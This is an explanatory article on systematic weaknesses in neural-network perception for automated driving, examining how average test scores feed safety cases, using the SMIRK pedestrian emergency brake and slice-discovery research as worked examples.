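# Systematic weaknesses in neural networks and the limits of safety arguments based on average performance

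## Perception networks, test scores and safety cases

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. After training on enough labelled photographs of streets, it can mark the people in new photographs, and developers usually judge it by its average accuracy. A systematic weakness is a recognisable kind of input, such as children or half-hidden pedestrians, on which the network fails far more often than it does on average. This becomes a safety problem when engineers use test results to argue that a machine is safe to use on the road. Camera perception for automated driving is the natural example, since the car has to detect pedestrians before it reaches them.

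### From the camera to the brake

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car". *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into two steps, first finding the corner coordinates of a box around each object and then labelling the contents of each box. Faster designs do both in one pass. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes with a confidence score. The system discards every box that scores below a threshold chosen by the developers.

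Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person, vehicle or sky, to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. At a modest camera resolution of 752 by 480 pixels, each image gets 360,960 labels. The outlines are finer than a box, but two people walking shoulder to shoulder appear as one patch of "person" pixels, so counting them takes a further step.

Neither output controls the car directly. In the platform that Paterson and colleagues outline, detections go into an object database along with data from other sensors. The database records what each object is and where it is, and estimates where it is heading. A decision component uses this information to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. A video camera supplies many frames a second, so the decision component normally has several chances to respond to the same pedestrian.

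A smaller system makes the steps easier to follow. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency brake for pedestrians called SMIRK, which runs only in a driving simulator, and published the complete safety argument for its camera component. It works like this:

1. The radar picks up an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision on the assumption that car and object both hold their course and speed.
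2. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector, a YOLO network with "pedestrian" as its only class.
3. If the detector returns a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and some hand-written rules check for nonsense (pedestrians do not fly).
4. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

If the detector returns no box for a pedestrian, the checks in the third step cannot correct the miss, because they can only block braking. The car drives on unless a later frame produces a detection. Borg and colleagues list this as one of two hazards. The other is "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because SMIRK only assists a human driver, who can still brake. That reason does not apply to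 a car without a driver.

### Scoring ten pedestrians

Suppose a few test images contain ten pedestrians, and annotators have drawn a true box around each. The detector returns nine boxes. Seven fit a pedestrian closely, one lies over a pedestrian but well off to the side, and one lies over a traffic cone. Two pedestrians have no box.

The usual test of whether an off-centre box counts as a detection is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match gives 1. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 20 × 100 = 2,000 pixels, the two boxes together cover 6,000, and the IoU is 0.33, so the box fails at the common threshold of 0.5. If it were only 10 pixels off, the IoU would be 0.6 and the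 box would pass.

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector finds seven of the ten pedestrians. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that it finds, here 70%, and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, here seven out of nine, or 78%. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the same nine boxes from the same detector give a recall of 80%, a miss rate of 20% and a precision of 89%.

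Real evaluations involve many choices like this. Borg and colleagues show a predicted box that is too large for the pedestrian and has an IoU of 0.4. Their test counts it as an error, even though braking for it would have been correct. They define a miss as a pedestrian with no predicted box at all, but their published hits and misses add up to the total number of pedestrians in the set, so they seem to have counted badly placed boxes as misses too. For test images within 80 metres, dividing their detector's hits by the number of images, including those with nobody in them, gives a score of 96.0%, while dividing by the number of pedestrians gives 99.8%.

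Getting from individual objects to one score takes a single further step, which Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, write out explicitly. Each object *i* gets an error *e*ᵢ, which is 0 if the network handled it correctly and 1 if it did not. The score for a test set of *N* objects is the mean:

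average error = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

For the ten pedestrians this is 3/10, the same as the miss rate. Every object has the same weight, so a child two metres from the bumper counts as much as an adult on the far pavement.

Developers of detectors often prefer mean average precision (mAP), which also accounts for false boxes. For each class, it summarises how precision falls as the confidence threshold is lowered and recall rises, and it then averages these results over the classes. mAP is more informative than a miss rate at one threshold, but it is still one number for the whole test set.

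### Test sets, operating conditions and exposure

Training adjusts the network's internal parameters until its outputs fit the training set. A score on those images would largely measure memory, so developers hold back a test set that plays no part in training. The two sets are hard to keep separate. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that consecutive video frames are almost identical. If one frame goes into training and the next into the test set, the score rises even though the network is no better at handling new images. Repeated testing on the same held-out images also inflates the score, though more slowly, because developers keep whichever version happens to do well on them.

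Borg and colleagues took more care than most. They used three of their simulator's eight human figures for development, two for internal tests and three for a final verification, which they left to engineers who had not helped build the model. The only child figure was in the verification set, so the training images contained no children.

Even a properly held-out score only predicts performance on images that resemble the test set. The right images to test on depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate, such as types of road, weather, time of day and other road users. SMIRK's ODD is very small, covering only single-lane asphalt roads in open country, in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who has to be upright. The ODD of a robotaxi in a city is far larger, and Abrecht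 and colleagues argue that nobody could specify it down to the level of colours and textures, so it remains a coarse description in human terms.

An ODD describes the situations a system can encounter, and exposure is how often each one occurs in real operation. Safety engineers typically treat risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare situation that kills people can matter as much as a common one that causes minor damage.

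The designers of a test set choose each condition's share of it, so that share is a different quantity from exposure. Children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's data, since one figure in eight is a child and every figure went through the same 616 scenarios. Borg and colleagues compare this with Swedish statistics, in which people under 20 account for 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrian accidents and 12% of the deadly ones. They aimed for roughly the mix in deadly accidents, with extra women for fairness. That choice is defensible, but none of these percentages measures exposure, which here would be how often a car on a country road meets a child.

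### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, rail and aerospace industries used safety cases before anyone needed one for a neural network. The case opens with a claim, an argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, and each of these eventually has to rest on evidence. Cut down to three lines, a case for SMIRK's detector might read:

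- Claim: on a country road in clear daylight, the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the emergency brake to do its job.
- Argument: a detector that misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres is reliable enough for this brake, and this one misses fewer.
- Evidence: on 92,592 held-out images from that range, it missed 165 pedestrians, or 0.18%.

The test score is only one of 34 items in the real safety case. Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK braked in every one, though two still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. Schwalbe and colleagues (2020) had already argued for this kind of variety in the evidence in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, using pedestrian detection as their example. The 0.18% in the evidence line is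 for the detector alone. After the second network screened the detector's output, the figure rose to 3.2%, still below 7%, because the screening rejected some real pedestrians along with the false detections.

Five documents come up again and again in this field:

- ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles and deals with hazards from faults in electronics and software.
- ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification or the performance of a function is not good enough.
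- ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI elements in series-production road vehicles.
- UL 4600 is a standard for products that operate without human supervision, built around the safety case; UL Standards & Engagement (2023), in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, announced its extension to driverless trucks.
- AMLAS, from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, is a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component, and the one that SMIRK's developers followed.

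A missed pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448, because the camera works and the software runs as written, but the detector still returns no box. In the standard's model, as Abrecht and colleagues describe it, something in the scene (a triggering condition) activates a shortcoming of the network, which then produces a wrong output. That output may or may not lead to dangerous behaviour by the vehicle; a misread road sign, for example, does no harm if the car was going to stop anyway.

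Paterson and colleagues use stop signs to show how a test score enters a safety argument. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs over that distance gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate and the decision component's logic to convert that chance into a requirement on frames. When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the detector must find it, in the right place, in 95% of them. Further requirements limit false detections and position errors. They combine all these requirements into one threshold, an mAP of at least 0.90, which the detector must also meet in rain, fog, glare and other listed conditions.

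Paterson and colleagues want developers to justify each of these translations. They are right to, because the translations turn a question about collisions into one about an average over images. In practice, the numbers may come from less rigorous sources. For SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 metres, the developers reused a threshold from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in simulation.

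Abrecht and colleagues say that average performance on a test set is not sufficient for safety-relevant uses, and SMIRK's internal test suggests why. The detector's recall was 99.86% over all 135,139 pedestrian images, but only 78.2% over the 778 in which the pedestrian was entering or leaving the picture, with the true box touching the edge. Those 778 images, about 0.6% of the total, account for 169 of the 191 misses. Someone stepping out from the roadside may first come into view at the edge of the picture.

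## The safety argument from average performance, premise by premise

The three-line case for SMIRK's detector goes straight from a miss rate on held-out images to a claim about braking on a country road. A lot has to be true for that step to work. Here is the argument with its assumptions written out, in the form most favourable to the engineer who makes it:

1. The network reaches a target score on held-out data.
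2. The test data represent operation.
3. The remaining errors are scattered, so later frames or other sensors catch them.
4. The errors are about equally harmful, or the score already weights them by harm.
5. A sufficiently low average risk is acceptable.

Therefore the component is safe enough.

### What follows if the premises hold

Premises 1 and 2 work like an opinion poll. If the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see on the road, the miss rate on the test set is a good estimate of the miss rate in use, and nobody needs to know how the network produces its outputs. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, because SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million learned parameters, which an inspector cannot read like source code. The estimate also becomes very precise with enough data. For a miss rate of 0.2% on 87,000 independent images, the typical sampling error is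 about 0.015 percentage points.

Under premise 3, a network with a mediocre per-frame score could still be excellent over a whole encounter with a pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of missing the same pedestrian in five consecutive frames is then 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million.

Premise 4 is less demanding than it sounds, because errors can differ in harm as long as they are not more common where the harm is greatest. Let *e* be the error in one encounter, 0 or 1 as before, and *h* the harm that a miss would cause there. The average harm is the mean of *e* × *h*. If misses are equally common whether *h* is high or low, this equals the mean of *e* times the mean of *h*, and halving the miss rate halves the average harm. If misses are more common where *h* is high, engineers can weight each error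 before averaging. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) describes a metric of this kind by Lyssenko and colleagues, which accounts for the distance between car and pedestrian because an error about someone close by is more likely to be critical.

Premise 5 compares the resulting risk with a limit. This is a value judgement, and people dispute it even when they accept the number.

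An engineer who can defend all five premises has shown that the expected harm over all encounters in the operational design domain is below a stated limit. This result is easy to recompute whenever somebody retrains the network, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the risk to any particular kind of pedestrian.

Few published safety cases rest on one average alone. Gauerhof argues that benchmark comparisons are the wrong kind of assessment for a safety argument, because the best method may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. Her dissertation reprints a 2018 safety case for pedestrian detection that lists fifteen kinds of evidence, one of them statistical evaluation, against the single risk that the network has learned the wrong features or that engineers have implemented it wrongly. SMIRK's case is similarly broad, so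 judging it fairly means checking which of the five premises its other requirements and tests support.

### SMIRK's requirements

Borg and colleagues adapted many of SMIRK's requirements from a 2020 paper, also included in Gauerhof's dissertation, about a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its requirements allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in at most one frame out of five, because the next component in the pipeline ignores changes that last a single frame. Engineers can therefore test the assumption that later frames catch the errors. The camera in that paper runs at 30 frames a second, so five frames cover a sixth of a second. SMIRK kept the five frames but runs at ten frames a second, so its window lasts half a second. A car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h travels almost ten metres in that time.

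The second network is the anomaly check, which rejects detections that do not resemble the training data.

| Requirement | What kind of measure it is | Detector alone | With anomaly check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | Average over images | 96.1% | 94.4% | Whether the images represent operation, whether misses cluster, how harmful they are |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | Average over images of the nearer range | 0.18% | 3.2% | The same, though it leaves out distant pedestrians |
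| At most 0.1% false boxes per image within 80 m | Average over images | 0.21% | 0.015% | Whether the few test objects represent everything else on a road |
| In 99% of five-frame sequences, no pedestrian within 80 m missed in more than 20% of frames | Average over short sequences | 99.87% | 97.7% | Whether the bad sequences belong to one kind of pedestrian |
| Identification irrespective of pose, size and appearance, within 50 m | Comparison of subsets, with no number | see below | see below | How large a difference is acceptable |

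The requirement for the nearer range barely weights errors by harm, because it tolerates seven failures in a hundred, the same as the 93% requirement does out to 80 metres. The limit on false boxes reflects harm more clearly. It is seventy times stricter than the limit on misses, which fits the developers' view that a driver cannot counteract ghost braking.

Only the five-frame requirement guards against misses that cluster in time, and SMIRK arguably fails it. As written, the requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. Borg and colleagues test it against a limit of 3%, and the system with its anomaly check reaches 2.3%. They conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, which is true under the 3% limit but not under the written limit of 1%.

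The last row is the closest SMIRK comes to ruling out systematic weaknesses. It names the right properties but sets no threshold, so testers have to judge for themselves whether the results are consistent enough.

### Do the test images represent operation?

For SMIRK this premise is almost true by construction, because the system operates in the same simulator that produced its test images. The operational design domain is a clear day on an empty rural road with at most one pedestrian, which is simple enough for a script to step through. Each human figure crosses the road from the left and from the right at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, and also walks or runs along the road in both directions, for a total of 616 scenarios per figure.

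Even so, a grid gives every combination the same share of the test, however common it is on the road. The car also stood still while the simulator recorded the images, although the brake is meant for moving cars. The verification set's 202,712 pedestrian images come from 1,848 scenarios with three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and all the results for men come from one computer model of a man. The set is therefore effectively much smaller than its image count, and its sampling error can't be calculated as it would be for an opinion poll.

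The premise is much harder to defend on real roads. The 2020 paper in Gauerhof's dissertation checks whether JAAD, a public set of dashboard videos, is adequate for a car meant for British roads in daylight. The videos contain no British crossings, no fog and no running pedestrians. Most of the people in them are closer than 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to decide whether to stop. The paper rejects the data set as insufficient for this car, so even a good score on it would have been little evidence of safety. The detector scored poorly anyway, with an average miss rate of 29% over a range of false-alarm rates, and 47% for unobstructed pedestrians only 50 to 75 pixels tall.

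The word "represent" is also ambiguous. The 2018 paper in the dissertation says that validation data must cover the situations relevant to the task but need not match how often they occur, since critical situations may be rare and still need adequate testing. This is good advice for finding weaknesses, but the plain average over such a test set no longer estimates the miss rate on the road. To recover that estimate, engineers have to reweight the results by how often each situation occurs in use. Reliability engineers call a description of these frequencies an operational profile. It is part of the probabilistic approach in *Reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning* (2023), which offers argument templates for machine-learning components and case studies on underwater and ground vehicles.

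### Are the errors scattered?

Borg and colleagues published counts for eight subsets as well as the overall score. They chose the subsets partly from what they knew of the technology's limits and partly for fairness. The recall figures here come from those counts.

| Subset of the verification set | Pedestrian images | Missed by detector | Recall | Missed with anomaly check | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
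| All | 202,712 | 4,255 | 97.9% | 7,017 | 96.5% |
| Nearer than 50 m | 86,856 | 165 | 99.8% | 2,927 | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 | 99.9% | 45 | 99.9% |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 | 98.7% | 1,882 | 96.7% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 3,538 | 97.6% | 5,134 | 96.5% |
| Touching the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 84.0% | 226 | 78.1% |
| Men (the construction worker) | 67,609 | 54 | 99.9% | 2,600 | 96.2% |
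| Women | 67,569 | 74 | 99.9% | 87 | 99.9% |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 93.9% | 4,329 | 93.6% |

On the published evidence, children are not a problem for this brake. They initially appear to be the weak subset, and they are the one the developers examine further, but nearly all of the child's misses come from beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply and a child covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the full system found the child in 99.4% of images.

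The edge of the picture is more of a problem, as it was in the internal test. The detector missed 165 pedestrians there and 165 nearer than 50 metres, and these are almost certainly the same images. The camera's view is about 40 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, so someone near the road touches the edge of the picture only when the car is less than 50 metres away. If so, the only pedestrians the detector missed within 50 metres were those entering or leaving the picture.

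The five-frame results also show this clustering. If the detector's 210 misses within 80 metres had fallen at random among the frames, about three sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did. That is only 0.13% of all sequences, so the detector still easily meets the requirement.

### The construction worker

The anomaly check compresses the part of the image around a detection into a much smaller set of numbers, tries to rebuild the image from them, and treats a bad reconstruction as a sign that the object is unfamiliar. The developers needed it because the detector alone produced twice the permitted number of false boxes, many of them around simple shapes such as pyramids. The check rejected every such shape.

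The check also added 2,762 missed detections of people, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were in images of the construction worker. The training set had contained a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. The likely explanation is that a man dressed for roadworks was too unlike them.

Borg and colleagues do not report a miss rate for the worker within 50 metres, but their counts allow an estimate. Each of the three pedestrians appears in about 29,000 images in that range, so the full system misses the worker in almost 9% of the worker's images, the child in 0.9% of the child's, and the woman in at most 0.3% of the woman's. SMIRK's average miss rate of 3.2% is within the required limit of 7%, but its estimated rate for the worker exceeds that limit.

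SMIRK's design prevents later frames from correcting these errors. Because its operational design domain never has more than one object in the scene, the developers adopted the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after the system rejects an object once, it keeps rejecting it whatever the next frames show. A single bad frame can therefore prevent braking for the whole encounter. The radar can't correct the error either, because SMIRK brakes only if the camera confirms what the radar finds, so the driver is the only remaining safeguard.

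The simulated drives did not reveal the problem. The developers identified 2,430 combinations of starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and picked 25 so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. This is a sensible way to limit the number of tests, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three or four particular values are combined. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 drives. SMIRK braked for him each time, and again when the developers repeated the drives with small random changes.

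### Harm and acceptability

SMIRK's scores give the same weight to every miss within a range, however little room the car has to stop. The simulated drives partly make up for this by recording whether the car hits anyone and at what speed. In one of the two collisions SMIRK cut the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second, and in the other it hardly slowed at all, a difference that an image-level miss rate cannot show. But 25 drives are too few to estimate an injury rate from the miss rates, and the published case includes no such estimate.

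The last premise gets the least support. As Borg and colleagues describe the ISO 21448 process, developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each known hazardous scenario, then estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. SMIRK's numerical limits, including the 93%, come from earlier work rather than from such a calculation. The limits on misses and false boxes come from a research paper. The developers' check in simulation supports the 93% as an engineering target, but it does not establish how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable on a real road, or whether that number should be the same for construction workers as for everyone else.

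## What counts as a systematic weakness

At close range, SMIRK misses the construction worker far more often than the woman or the child. Most engineers would call that a systematic weakness without needing a definition, but less obvious cases require one because people looking for a pattern can see one in any set of failures. The idea of a systematic weakness comes from medical imaging, where a radiologist found a similar gap in performance in a network that reads chest X-rays.

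### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Its overall AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the team scored the two groups separately, the network reached 0.94 on cases with a drain and only 0.77 on cases without one.

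Four out of five pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did badly on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain subsets that are not labelled as such, and the network does much better on some than on others. They found it where a subset was rare, had poor labels or showed only subtle visual signs, and where the network could rely on a feature like the drain instead of the disease. In another of their tests, a network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the metadata available to developers.

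### A gap in performance

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, give the gap a formal definition. A network *h* performs worse on a slice *S* if

E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 1] < E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 0] − ε

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is its correct label, and ℓ is a measure of performance such as accuracy. *S* is 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for all others, and E means the average. The condition holds when average performance is lower inside the slice than outside it by more than a margin ε. The right margin depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues use 10 percentage points of accuracy in their experiments.

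Gannamaneni and colleagues mostly use a ratio instead, and count a slice as weak if its error rate is at least 1.5 times the average. The two rules give different results for SMIRK:

| Slice | Miss rate inside | Miss rate outside | Gap in points | Ratio to average | Weak by 10-point margin | Weak by 1.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the edge of the picture (detector alone) | 16.0% | 2.0% | 14 | 7.6 | Yes | Yes |
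| Children (detector alone) | 6.1% | 0.1% | 6 | 2.9 | No | Yes |
| Construction worker within 50 m (with anomaly check, estimated) | 9.0% | 0.6% | 8 | 2.7 | No | Yes |

The 10-point margin does not flag the construction worker, although his miss rate exceeds SMIRK's own limit of 7%. A margin that large suits networks that are wrong fairly often. For a safety-relevant detector, it makes more sense to base the margin on the miss rate that the safety case allows. The ratio, by contrast, can flag differences that may not matter, such as a tripling of a one-in-a-million miss rate.

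The result also depends on whether the slice is compared with the rest of the data or with the overall average, which includes the slice. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the data, its gap to the average is (1 − *p*) times its gap to the rest. This makes little difference for a slice of 1%, but for a slice of 80% the gap shrinks to a fifth, so a weakness that affects most inputs can be easy to miss.

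### Why a gap is not enough

Anyone can satisfy the inequality by collecting all the errors into one slice. SMIRK's detector missed 4,255 pedestrians in the verification set, and a slice of exactly those pedestrians has a miss rate of 100%. But the slice is useless because it contains no information beyond the list of errors. For this reason, Gannamaneni and colleagues require membership of a slice to depend on something other than whether the network was wrong.

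Defining a group by something other than the errors is not enough, because a list of file numbers would meet that requirement and could happen to pick out every miss. The images in the group must also share a property that new images could have. Researchers call this coherence, and they disagree about what it consists of.

#### A concept that an expert would recognise

Eyuboglu and colleagues call a slice coherent if it captures a concept familiar to an expert in the field. A physician recognizes "collapsed lungs without chest drains," and a safety engineer recognizes "adult, heavily occluded" and can look for such cases in the operational design domain and collect more examples.

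But people find concepts very easily, even among random errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images on which a network often failed to detect an object such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from two slice discovery methods, and others were random samples of the network's errors. The students described where they thought the network was failing and marked the images that matched their description. On average, about 13 of the 20 images matched in the groups from the two methods, compared with almost 9 in the random groups.

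The researchers then gathered more images matching each description and tested the network on them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below average. For the two methods' slices, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. How well a description fitted the images was therefore almost no guide to whether the network was really weak there. Only a quarter of the slices got the same description from all three students who saw them.

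Johnson and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the search methods, which look for errors and so can return the worst images from a group on which the network does well overall. A grid of twenty missed giraffes behind trees doesn't show that the network tends to miss such giraffes, because the grid leaves out the ones the network detected.

I would still use human concepts to define a systematic weakness, but the description has to come first. The slice then consists of everything that fits the description, including the inputs the network handles correctly. This takes more work, but it removes the selection effect.

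#### Errors with the same cause in the training data

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) calls a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason". The paper makes this precise with influence functions, which estimate how much the network's loss on a test image would change if developers removed one training image and retrained the network. Doing this for every training image gives each test image a list of influences. Two errors count as having the same cause if their lists are similar.

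This is closer to what a developer needs to know to repair the network. Suppose a network trained on hip X-rays from one hospital has learned to rely on traces of that hospital's scanner, and also fails on patients of a kind missing from its training data. An expert might see only a mixed set of missed fractures, while the influences could separate the two problems.

In the simplest case, where only the network's last layer counts, Wang and colleagues show that their method groups two images together if the network represents them similarly and is wrong about them in a similar way. This similarity is useful for sorting errors, but it is a weaker sense of "the same reason" than a shared cause such as fog. Computing the groups also requires the training data and the network's internals, and a safety assessor may have neither. Someone must then name each group before comparing it with an operational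 design domain.

#### Error that rises with the fit of a hypothesis

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a written hypothesis, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images, scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis describes a systematic weakness if errors become more likely as the score rises. They object to using a simple gap in error rates because a subgroup's high error rate may come from noisy grouping, or from the vision-language model detecting things that are not there.

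Testing whether errors rise with a property's score works well for properties that come in degrees. If occlusion causes misses, a pedestrian who is 80% hidden should be harder to detect than one who is 40% hidden, and a steady rise is better evidence than a single comparison. The test works less well for properties that a pedestrian either has or lacks. Someone is not more of a construction worker because the scoring model is more confident that they are one. If the detector missed a third of construction workers regardless of how clearly they appeared, the error rate would stay flat across the confident matches, and the test could overlook a serious weakness.

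#### Coherence for a safety case

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) replaces human judgement with a geometric measure of how compactly a slice's members lie together, which needs no slice labels. This makes searches easier to automate, but closeness is only a proxy for a shared concept. Some properties are also hard for a person to name by looking. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to characteristics of the image signal that hospital records do not contain. An imaging engineer might recognise such a property when a physician does not, so the choice of expert matters.

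In a safety case, the definition must include a recognisable concept, because safety cases contain claims about children, darkness and rain. A systematic weakness is a slice of inputs that people can identify by a stated property without knowing where the network failed, and on which the network's error rate is higher than elsewhere by a margin that matters. That error rate must be calculated over all members of the slice, and the difference must also appear on new data. Shared training influences and rising error are good evidence of a systematic weakness, but neither is necessary.

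### How it differs from other kinds of failure

If errors are random, no nameable property helps to predict them. To test search methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulate a network that fails on one chosen slice and scatter its other errors at random, so there is probably no second weakness to find. Real test sets are harder to interpret because random errors also form clumps. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that some discovered slices reflect noisy failures, and prioritizes those whose members lie close together and receive consistent wrong predictions.

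An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to fool the network, often in a way that people barely notice. A weak slice usually consists of ordinary images and can exist without an attacker. The two can overlap. Abrecht and colleagues, for example, describe a patch in the scene that makes a network miss a stop sign. Once such patches are on real signs, "stop signs with this patch" is a slice like any other, except that an attacker decides how often cars encounter it.

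Distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in development, can create a weakness or make an existing one more common, but a weakness can also exist without it. In the definition by Eyuboglu and colleagues, training and test data come from the same distribution, and a network can still fail on a rare part of it. A test set that perfectly represented driving conditions would therefore make the measured average accurate but would not remove any weak slices.

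Research on fairness has studied systematic gaps for years, mainly between groups defined by skin colour or gender. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila argue in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) that this focus is too narrow for safety, which has to consider every property that could affect performance. A fairness audit would not check, for example, whether a detector misses pedestrians at the edge of the picture, because they are not a social group. Fairness can also be stricter than safety. A detector that finds one group 99.99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time may be safe enough for both, but people in the second group could still reasonably object.

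### Weak slices and the language of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 calls the network's shortcoming a functional insufficiency and its wrong output an output insufficiency. For SMIRK, the triggering condition is a pedestrian at the edge of the picture, and the output insufficiency is the missing box. The weak slice shows a statistical link between the two but doesn't identify the functional insufficiency that connects them.

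Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, define the insufficiencies of neural networks as "systematic and latent weaknesses", which sounds like the same thing but covers much more. They list five:

- lack of generalisation, when inputs differ from the training data, even within the operational design domain
- lack of robustness to disturbances such as dirt on the lens
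- lack of explainability
- lack of plausibility, such as pedestrians in physically impossible places
- lack of efficiency, including slow computation

A lack of efficiency need not produce a weak slice, because a network that is too slow is slow for everyone. Poor generalisation may produce one, and Sämann and colleagues give new kinds of clothing as an example. They also distinguish an error, such as a missed pedestrian, from a failure, which is a malfunction of the whole driving system. A weak slice is a pattern of errors, which may or may not lead to failures.

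Abrecht and colleagues go one step further back, to what they call safety concerns, the sources from which insufficiencies arise. They expanded an earlier list of nine to fourteen, in four categories:

| Category | Safety concerns | How they can lead to weak slices, or hide them |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limits to specifying the operational design domain; incomplete coverage of it; change over time | Nobody collects images of a new kind of road user, such as people on electric scooters |
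| Data | Leakage between data sets; poor labels; bias; mismatch between data sources | Some groups, such as wheelchair users, have few examples |
| Network | Side effects of design and training choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | Training favours common cases, and engineers cannot read the reason for an error from the network |
| Evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases | An average covers up the weak slice, or the test set contains no examples of it |

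A single weak slice can result from several of the fourteen concerns, so "systematic weakness" would be out of place as another item on the list. The list is useful after someone has found a weak slice. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the same wrong output can come from different concerns and need different remedies. For example, adding images of wheelchair users would help if the training set had too few, but not if the existing ones had the wrong labels.

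### Hard cases

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila give the example of a network that tells cats from dogs but does badly on one dog breed, when many of the pictures of that breed came from a different camera. In the test set, the breed looks like a weak slice. If the camera is the cause, new pictures of the same dogs from another camera will show no gap in performance, so the breed is not a weakness of the network, while "pictures from this camera" probably is. Establishing which is responsible is a separate problem. The distinction matters for safety because a developer who blames the breed will spend money on more photographs of those dogs and leave the camera problem in place. But if the breed and the camera also go together in actual use, the owners of those dogs will get bad results whatever the cause.

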